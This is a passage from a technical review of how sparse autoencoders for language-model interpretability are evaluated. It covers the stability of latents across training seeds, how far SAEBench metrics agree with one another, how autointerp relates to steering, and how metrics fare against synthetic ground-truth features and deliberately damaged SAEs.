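But these comparisons are not fully independent, because they use the same training text and the same test concepts. A design that suits the concept "nurse" may have that advantage at every L0. A consistent lead across L0 values is good evidence against random fluctuation, but it can't replace testing on a wider range of concepts.

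### How many latents two training runs share

SAEs trained with different seeds differ in both their scores and the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

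By this definition, two SAEs with 32k latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131k latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

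The share depends on the architecture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many SAEs with 16k latents on GPT-2, including 96 in their main setting. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. At an L0 of about 60, they found:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
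|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained for several sparsity levels) | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

A benchmark that scored reproducibility would therefore rank ReLU, which is last in SAEBench, above the TopK designs. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK. Neither comparison includes Matryoshka SAEs. Reproducibility also depends on sparsity, since the stable share of TopK latents fell from 62% at an L0 of 32 to 50% at an L0 of 80.

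Longer training reduces the unstable share but doesn't eliminate it. In the main TopK setting, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead proposes a dictionary-learning method that computes a sparse code for each activation separately, and reports more consistent results across seeds on vision and language models.

An SAE's scores can vary much less across random seeds than its latents do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents from an SAE harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents fire less often, and together they cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Different SAEs therefore seem to divide that region differently without losing much information.

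Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and also found that SAEs with similar scores can have mostly different latents. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its latents with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared only 29%, although many of its SAEBench scores were already close to those of the 500-million-token SAE.

Ghosh and colleagues don't test these score gaps against reseed noise, but the thresholds from the audit allow a rough check. For one ReLU SAE with 16k latents, cutting the data from 500 million tokens to 5 million lowered SCR from 0.268 to 0.253, which is well within the noise. Sparse probing at k = 1 fell from 0.805 to 0.756, a drop of 0.049, which exceeds its threshold of 0.035.

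Unstable latents might also explain why the training seed matters so much for sparse probing at k = 1. If the best latent for "nurse" exists in one run but not in another, the two runs' scores for that task will differ at every checkpoint. However, the concepts in SAEBench are mostly broad, and latents that fire often tend to be stable. Researchers could settle this by checking how many of the latents selected by sparse probing in one run reappear in the others.

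## How far the metrics agree with one another

Two metrics can rank the same SAEs differently even if each gives consistent scores across seeds. A weak correlation between two metrics may mean that they measure different things, as researchers often assume, but it can also have other causes.

### Three causes of a weak correlation

- The metrics may measure different real qualities. Each metric would then agree with itself on repeated runs, and the correlation would stay weak however often the evaluator repeated the tests.
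- The scores may be noisy. Averaging over more seeds, checkpoints or concepts should then strengthen the correlation.
- The SAEs may hardly differ. Adding more varied SAEs should then strengthen the correlation, even with the same number of runs.

Noise pulls a correlation towards zero by a predictable amount. Suppose each score is an SAE's true value on that metric plus independent noise. A metric's reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences between SAEs, and the expected correlation between metrics $X$ and $Y$ is

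$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{SAE}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{SAE}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

This holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and roughly for rank correlations. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both metrics have a noise of 0.01, the result depends heavily on how much the SAEs vary:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Expected correlation |
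|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Independent noise can't make a positive correlation negative on average, although the correlation in a small sample can be negative by chance. A reliably negative correlation therefore points to a real trade-off or to a third factor, such as L0, that affects the two metrics in opposite ways.

### Agreement among the SAEBench metrics

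Chanin computed Spearman's ρ between metrics on two sets of four SAEs from the audit, leaving out metrics whose checkpoint noise exceeded the spread between SAEs. On the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ a lot, the average ρ is 0.44 across 30 metrics. On the four similar Matryoshka variants, it is 0.08 across 17 metrics.

One would expect this drop if the similar SAEs hardly differ in quality. If 30 metrics ranked four SAEs at random, their average ρ would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.44 is very unlikely to be due to chance. For 17 metrics the standard deviation is about 0.05, so 0.08 is compatible with no agreement. Both averages count each setting of a metric as a separate metric. TPP at N = 50 should agree with TPP at N = 100 whatever TPP measures, so agreement between different kinds of test is probably weaker than 0.44.

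The 0.44 is also weak evidence that the metrics agree about architectures. Only two of the six pairs compare BatchTopK with Matryoshka at the same L0. The other four differ in L0, so metrics that improve with L0 would tend to rank them the same way even if they ranked the two architectures differently.

On the Matryoshka variants, the ρ between sparse probing with one latent and with ten is −0.4, although both use the same tasks and SAEs. Chanin presents this as a stark contradiction within one family of metrics, but four SAEs are too few to establish it. With four SAEs and no ties, swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes ρ by 0.2 to 0.6, and two unrelated metrics would have a ρ of −0.4 or lower 38% of the time.

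The training seed has a large effect on sparse probing at k = 1, but it can't directly explain this disagreement, because both settings used the same four trained SAEs. An SAE that splits concepts over several latents could rank low at k = 1 and catch up at k = 10. The comparison uses only one training seed per variant, so another seed could give a different ρ.

A deliberately damaged SAE gives clearer evidence that some metrics measure different things. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Autointerp and both versions of sparse probing gave almost the same scores as before, because they don't use the decoder. SCR at N = 10 fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Two SAEs with the same encoder but different decoders can therefore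 get the same probing score but very different RAVEL scores, even without noise.

Karvonen and colleagues also found disagreements that are too consistent to be noise. P-anneal SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption, but Gated SAEs do better on loss recovered. Matryoshka SAEs lead on absorption and SCR but rank fifth of seven on loss recovered at low L0. Two metrics can have a fairly high correlation and still rank different architectures first. If another metric moved Matryoshka from fifth to first and left the other six architectures in order, its ρ with loss recovered would still be 0.64.

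Studies of medical images give mixed results on whether SAEs with better reconstruction also have better latents. *MedSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs with better reconstruction tended to have latents that matched individual image classes more closely, though the latents became less class-specific at very low L0. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compared SAEs on trained image models with SAEs on a random-weight baseline. Their reconstruction scores overlapped, but classifiers using the baseline's latents reached an AUC of at most 0.651, against about 0.82 to 0.85 for the best SAEs on the trained models. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee useful latents, but this comparison doesn't show how well reconstruction ranks SAEs trained on the same model.

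### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues used far more SAEs to test whether interpretability predicts usefulness for steering. Their 90 SAEs cover every combination of three language models, five architectures and six L0 levels. For each SAE, they scored 1,000 latents with SAEBench's autointerp test and averaged the scores of 100 picked at random.

They then steered the model with each of the 100 latents and scored the results as in *AxBench*, using the latent's description as the concept. For each latent, they used five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and five others to measure the result.

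Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the two scores is 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The metrics therefore put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated metrics. The association is positive, but it is too weak for anyone to choose an SAE for steering by its autointerp score alone. It also varies between groups of SAEs:

| Held fixed | Group | Number of SAEs | τ | p-value |
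|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| | 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| | 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| | 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| | 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| | 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Architecture | BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| | Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| | JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| | ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| | TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Model | Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
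| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues call the ranges they give for these groups confidence intervals, but the ranges show where τ would usually fall if the two scores were unrelated. For a group of 15 SAEs, that range is about −0.37 to 0.37, and only the group with an L0 of 50 falls outside it. The negative values at an L0 of 520 and for Gated SAEs could easily be due to chance. The results for Qwen and for an L0 of 50 survive a correction for testing 14 groups, though the result for an L0 of 50 only just does. τ falls almost steadily as L0 rises, which suggests that autointerp is a better guide to steering among very sparse SAEs.

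### Pooling SAEs with different L0 values

Pooling SAEs with different L0 values can create a correlation that doesn't exist at any one L0, or hide one that does. Here are made-up scores for three designs, each trained at two L0 values:

| Design | L0 | Autointerp | Steering | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| B | 50 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| C | 50 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
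| A | 500 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| B | 500 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| C | 500 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

At each L0, autointerp and steering rank the designs in opposite orders, so τ is −1. Pooling all six SAEs gives 15 pairs. The two metrics disagree on the 6 pairs with equal L0 but agree on the other 9, because both scores fall as L0 rises. The pooled τ is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Autointerp and TPP rank the designs identically at each L0, but TPP rises with L0 while autointerp falls, so their pooled τ is −0.2.

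Wang and colleagues hold one design axis fixed at a time. They compute τ within each L0 level and average the six values, then do the same for architecture and for model. The average is 0.33 with the model fixed, 0.26 with the architecture fixed and 0.17 with L0 fixed. The interval for the L0-fixed average, −0.03 to 0.36, includes zero. Part of the overall correlation therefore probably comes from differences in L0.

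When one axis is held fixed, the other two still vary. For example, the 15 SAEs at each L0 come from three models, and the average steering score is higher on Qwen (0.171) than on Gemma-2-2B (0.133). If Qwen's latents are also easier to describe, this difference between models would be enough to produce a positive τ.

A test of whether autointerp can pick the best architecture for steering should hold the model and L0 fixed. The 90 SAEs form 18 groups of five that share a model and L0, with ten pairs in each group, so Wang and colleagues could run this test without training new SAEs.

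Pooling also makes the agreement between *CE-Bench* and SAEBench's autointerp scores harder to interpret. Across 48 SAEs that differ in L0, width and architecture, Spearman's ρ is 0.55 for the basic *CE-Bench* score and 0.71 after subtracting the tuned sparsity term. L0 alone might correlate substantially with the autointerp scores on these SAEs. Reporting that correlation as a baseline would show how much the contrasting stories add.

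### Selecting latents for steering

Many latents have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis after selecting latents that do. They amplified one latent at a time tenfold, ran the model on the neutral opening "From my experience,", and measured how much the probability of the most likely next token changed. Keeping only the latents that caused large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B.

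They report that the link with interpretability then disappears (τ = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). But this τ compares autointerp scores with each SAE's percentage gain in steering score from the selection, not with its steering score afterwards. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% but still steers better. SAEs with higher autointerp scores tended to start with higher steering scores, which would make their percentage gains smaller.

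Luck probably also contributes to the gains, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. The result still shows that autointerp can't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection. To show that interpretability is irrelevant among good steering latents, Wang and colleagues would need to correlate the selected latents' autointerp scores with their final steering scores.

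Both analyses also have the problem that each SAE was tested on a different set of 100 concepts, drawn from its own latents. One SAE's list includes gravitational lensing, while another's includes "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". Almost any technical answer would fit the second description, even if the latent did very little. Such differences in difficulty add noise and weaken the correlation.

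Wrong descriptions have the opposite effect. They lead the autointerp judge to predict the latent's activity badly and the steering judge to look for a concept that the latent doesn't produce. Both scores fall, which creates a positive correlation that has little to do with the SAE. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Testing every SAE on one shared list of concepts, with labelled examples to choose the latents, would remove most of both effects.

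There is also good reason to expect a real difference between interpretability and steering, because autointerp tests when a latent fires, while steering depends on what its decoder direction does to the output. For this reason, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad et al.) recommends choosing latents by their effect on the output. The paper also scores how far each latent fires on the same tokens that its decoder direction promotes. Latents with high scores were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

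### Agreement on individual latents

Correlations across the latents of a single SAE avoid the pooling problem because the latents share the same model, architecture and L0. They can also use thousands of data points instead of four.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) compares autointerp with sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts for each latent, and the paper counts how many of them activated it. Across 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE of width one million, the correlation between sensitivity and autointerp is only 0.24.

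Both noise and real differences between the metrics contribute to this low figure. Most latents with high sensitivity but low autointerp scores looked interpretable on inspection, so Tian and colleagues attribute those cases to errors in autointerp. Latents with high autointerp scores but low sensitivity are a more serious problem. Of 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts.

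Tian and colleagues then asked people to judge texts that did not activate such easily described latents. The judges rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the latent. Some latents are therefore easy to describe but do not activate on many texts that fit the description.

Sensitivity and autointerp scores could even be negatively correlated across SAEs of different widths. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, whereas autointerp scores rise with width in SAEBench. An evaluator therefore can't infer how well two metrics will agree on a ranking of SAEs from how well they correlate across individual latents.

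Different versions of autointerp also disagree. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four of them on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

- Detection asks a judge which passages activate a latent.
- Fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.
- Simulation asks the judge to predict the latent's activation on each token.
- Purity measures whether the strongest activations are limited to the described concept.

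On Pythia, repeating each test with a new random draw of activating examples gave a reliability across latents of 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation and purity. With this much noise, fuzzing and detection scores from separate draws would correlate at only about √(0.35 × 0.18) ≈ 0.25, even if the two tests measured exactly the same quality.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the testing pipeline affect scores more than the SAE architecture does. This matters more to someone who selects individual latents than to someone who compares SAEs by average score, because errors on individual latents partly cancel in an average.

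Even the gap between average scores depends on the metric. On Pythia, the average scores of Matryoshka and standard SAEs differ by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but by only 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. With about 250 latents per SAE, the standard error is roughly 0.09, so only the simulation gap is clearly larger than sampling error.

A single test, repeated enough times, can give consistent results across human and language-model judges. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), judges had to spot an intruder, a text that doesn't activate the latent, among texts that do. Accuracy across 56 latents correlated between judges at 0.58 to 0.91, and at 0.77 or more when the smallest language model was excluded.

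### What disagreement reveals about a single metric

A weak correlation between two metrics doesn't show which one is flawed, and both may be sound. Zhang and Wang list five properties that a good set of latents should have: no duplicates, coverage of the model's concepts, one concept per latent, no dead latents, and few active latents per input. They argue that many existing metrics reflect several of these properties. Two sound metrics can therefore disagree because they weight the properties differently.

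Metrics also weight individual latents differently. Autointerp counts every sampled latent equally, whereas reconstruction depends more on the most active latents. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. An SAE with thousands of latents could have a high autointerp score even if none of its ten most frequently firing latents were interpretable.

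Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are valid, because they may share a weakness. SCR and TPP take their texts from the same two datasets, and sparse probing and autointerp both ignore the decoder. A metric that disagrees with all the others may be faulty, or it may be the only one that detects a real problem. An absorption metric that favoured Matryoshka SAEs would have looked like an outlier when researchers judged SAEs mainly by reconstruction.

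An evaluator can start by checking whether each metric gives consistent results when repeated on the same SAEs. If a metric doesn't, its disagreement with other metrics means little. If two metrics are each consistent but still disagree at a fixed model, width and L0, they probably measure different properties. Finding out whether either property is the one that matters requires a test on known features.

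## Whether the metrics track real quality

A metric can give consistent scores and separate SAEs clearly but still measure nothing useful. Suppose an evaluator ranked SAEs by the average size of their encoder weights. Each SAE would get the same score on every run, and different architectures would probably get different scores, but the scores would be a poor basis for choosing an SAE. To find out whether a metric measures quality, researchers need cases where they already know which SAE is better.

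One way to test a metric is to generate artificial activations from known features and check whether SAEs that recover those features score higher. This is informative only if the artificial activations resemble a language model's. Another way is to damage an SAE trained on a real language model, or stop part of it from learning, and check whether its score falls. This is informative only if the change affects the part of the SAE that the metric measures.

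### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* for the first kind of test. It has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and it generates an activation vector in four steps:

1. It selects which features are present. The most common ones appear in 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%, and some tend to appear together.
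2. It gives each present feature $i$ a random strength $c_i$, which averages between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can only be present if its parent is, just as a picture can't show a golden retriever without showing a dog. At most one child of each parent can be present, and a stronger parent makes the child stronger.
4. It adds up the present features and a fixed bias, so that $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

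An average input contains about 34 features. The SAEs receive only the activation vectors and have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number needed to represent every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The features overlap slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model of Gemma-2-2B's size would have about the same overlap if it represented a billion features.

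Two scores compare an SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the latents point in the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, and averages over them:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. A perfect SAE scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.15.

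The F1 score measures whether the latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction and combines the detector's precision and recall. Several latents can be matched to the same feature, so an SAE with ten copies of one good latent could have a high F1 but not a high MCC.

### The ranking on known features

Matryoshka SAEs recover the features best as measured by MCC and F1, although they explain less variance than other designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs have the best reconstruction but score poorly on both. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fall between the two, with similar results.

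Even the best SAE, Matryoshka, reaches an F1 of only about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations reach 0.974. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate detection threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. Tuning a threshold for each latent would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

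The Matching Pursuit result clearly shows that explained variance can rise while an SAE's features get worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the features overlap more. The other architectures then explained less variance, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their MCC and F1 fell. When features overlap more, many combinations of wrong features add up to nearly the right activation, and a more flexible encoder is better at finding them.

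The overall pattern held when the correlations, the hierarchy or the features' frequency changed, but not when how much the features' strengths varied did. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 towards 10, MCC rose and F1 fell for every architecture, and standard ReLU SAEs had the best MCC. They don't know why. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a real language model, so even a ranking based on ground truth depends on assumptions about the data.

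The agreement with SAEBench is also weaker support than it seems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the lead of Matryoshka SAEs in both benchmarks as a sign that their synthetic data is realistic. But Chanin uses the same data to argue that SCR and TPP, which account for part of that lead in SAEBench, are unreliable. If those metrics are unreliable, agreement with them is weak evidence that the data is realistic.

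Later users have changed the benchmark. The largest synthetic experiment in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gives the SAE 16,384 latents, one for each feature, and removes the link between a child feature's strength and its parent's, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

### SAEBench metrics against the known features

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, using five architectures at seven L0 values, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics:

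- Sparse probing has 92 tasks, which ask whether a feature or a combination of two or three features is present. The combinations represent concepts such as "the letter L", which a model might store as separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter.
- TPP has 60 groups of four sibling features in place of groups of professions.
- SCR has 9 to 12 pairs of features, in which one plays the role of profession and the other of gender.

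Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this method can't test them.

As a control, some tasks use only the 12,288 rarer features, which the SAEs have no room to represent. A valid metric should correlate with MCC on the features an SAE could have learned and much less on the others. These are the values of Spearman's ρ with MCC:

| Metric and features tested | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
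|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Probing, combinations | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Probing, single rare features (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 SAEs, two unrelated rankings would have a ρ beyond ±0.33 about 5% of the time.

Sparse probing passes the test. This is slightly surprising, because probing uses only the encoder and MCC measures only the decoder, but training usually improves both together. The main weakness of sparse probing is that it can't show which of two good SAEs is better when the concepts are easy. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE has an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

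TPP has no correlation with MCC at N = 10. It does better at larger N, but it always tracks MCC more closely on the rare features that the SAEs were not expected to learn. Chanin suspects TPP responds to some mixing of features.

SCR seems to track quality reasonably well at N = 10, but the relationship reverses at larger N, reaching −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500. Zeroing that many latents probably removes mostly unrelated ones, which may also happen late in training. Even at N = 10, an ideal SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

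The values of N don't transfer directly to real SAEs. Zeroing 50 of 4,096 latents removes 1.2% of them, the same share as zeroing 800 in a 65k SAE. The reversal might therefore occur at a larger N in the SAEs that SAEBench tests.

These correlations also pool SAEs with different L0 values. MCC tends to rise with L0, while F1 falls for most architectures, so any score that rises with L0 will tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP shows this pattern at N = 500 (ρ = +0.60 with MCC and −0.49 with F1). L0 alone is less likely to explain the results for SCR at N = 500, which correlates negatively with both (−0.64 with MCC and −0.42 with F1). Comparing the five architectures within each L0 level would show whether a metric gives better architectures higher scores, and the data for this already exists.

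### Probe settings and other synthetic data

SCR also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the SAE, the number of examples in each batch when the evaluator trains the classifier:

| Batch size | ρ between SCR (N = 10) and MCC |
|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 |
| 16 (SAEBench's setting) | +0.79 |
| 32 | +0.70 |
| 64 | +0.54 |

SAEBench's batch size does best, but someone who raised it to save time could get a less valid metric without noticing. This comparison uses only one set of tasks. Over three sets, the correlation at SAEBench's batch size averages only +0.64, so some of the differences between batch sizes may be noise.

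Chanin then repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data, with five newly trained SAEs for each. The table gives ρ with MCC, first with the ideal and damaged SAEs included and then, where available, for the trained SAEs alone:

| Synthetic data | Probing, k = 16 | TPP, N = 10 | SCR, N = 10 | Probing, trained only | SCR, trained only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.58 | +0.18 | +0.64 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
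| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | +0.98 | +0.75 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features half as frequent | +0.68 | +0.65 | +0.55 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.13 | +1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin thinks the swing in SCR's ρ from +0.90 to −0.10 is too large for noise in the tasks to explain. However, with only five SAEs, the ρ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5, and probing's ρ swings just as widely, from 0 to 1. Chanin discounts the zero for probing because MCC doesn't rise steadily with L0 on that data, but the same irregularity could affect SCR.

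TPP also does clearly better on all three variants than on the original data, which weakens the case against it. Part of the improvement may come from the ideal and damaged SAEs, which are easy to rank. The evidence against SCR at large N is strong, but the evidence against TPP at N = 10 depends a lot on one synthetic dataset.

A problem specific to sparse probing is that its correlation on the control features rises from +0.23 on the original data to +0.67 and +0.73 on two of the variants. When rare features fire more often or more strongly, a probe can apparently detect them through related latents, even if the SAE has no latent for them.

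### A synthetic test that TopK wins

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with simpler data:

| | *SynthSAEBench* | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average similarity to nearest feature | 0.15 | About 0.36 |
| Features present per input | 34 | 20 |
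| Correlation and hierarchy | Yes | No |
| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| L0 of the SAE | 15 to 45 | 20 |
| Best recovery | Matryoshka | TopK |

The 0.36 figure follows from the number of features and dimensions. Their data is easier in some ways, because the features are independent and the SAE has exactly the right width and L0. But the features are much more crowded, which makes them harder to tell apart.

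When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

When feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to 3 in a million, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

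Those percentages give the same weight to a feature that appears three times in a million inputs as to one that appears sixty thousand times. An SAE that recovered only the most common 8% of features would have the right direction for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and one that recovered the most common 43% would have it for almost 99%. TopK still does much better than the other three when features are weighted by how often they occur, but the others no longer look like near-total failures.

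The two rankings don't conflict over TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out of their comparison. They do conflict over Matryoshka. The hierarchy could explain this, since Matryoshka training is designed for general and specific features and has nothing to exploit when features are independent. However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*, which has a hierarchy, and Matryoshka came last there too:

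| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 20 | Similarity to true features, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Similarity to true features, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and differences in training settings are likely part of it. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted JumpReLU to this data and added a new loss for dead latents to Matryoshka. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAE performance and stability depend heavily on the training recipe.

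The gap between TopK and BatchTopK also points to training, because the two designs are closely related and Gerasimov and colleagues found them nearly identical in reconstruction and stability on GPT-2. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter, per-input limit gives it less room to find alternative solutions. One could test this by starting a BatchTopK SAE at the solution that TopK found. If it stays there, the original run failed to find a good solution, and if it moves away, the BatchTopK objective is the cause.

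Their results on *SynthSAEBench* also complicate their main message about reconstruction. High explained variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. But at an L0 of 20, ranking the four architectures by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by similarity. At an L0 of 100, the two rankings differ only in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost tied. Reconstruction would have been a good guide to the ranking in this case, but a bad one for Matching Pursuit.

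### Shuffled and random SAEs

Tests on real activations avoid the question of realistic data. Besides the Gemma Scope SAE with a shuffled decoder, Chanin tested a version with random weights and a threshold tuned to give the same L0. These are the scores, from a reduced version of the tests:

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
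| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

An SAE with a shuffled decoder is useless for steering or editing a model, so probing and autointerp scores alone are not enough to choose an SAE for those purposes. These metrics may still rank ordinary SAEs well, because training never produces a good encoder with a shuffled decoder, and probing predicted decoder quality fairly well on the synthetic data.

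SCR and TPP, which Chanin recommends avoiding, pass this test, at least on average. The TPP result is less certain than Chanin suggests. The original SAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is not statistically significant.

Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing, and the random SAE closes about two-thirds of the gap between that and the original SAE's score. With 16,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with any broad concept by chance. This leaves only the range above the random SAE's score for differences between architectures.

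### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a subtler form of damage. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens, but prevented one part from learning freely:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
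- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that each latent responds to stays random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

Their headline is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The detailed results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 are less dramatic:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
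|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
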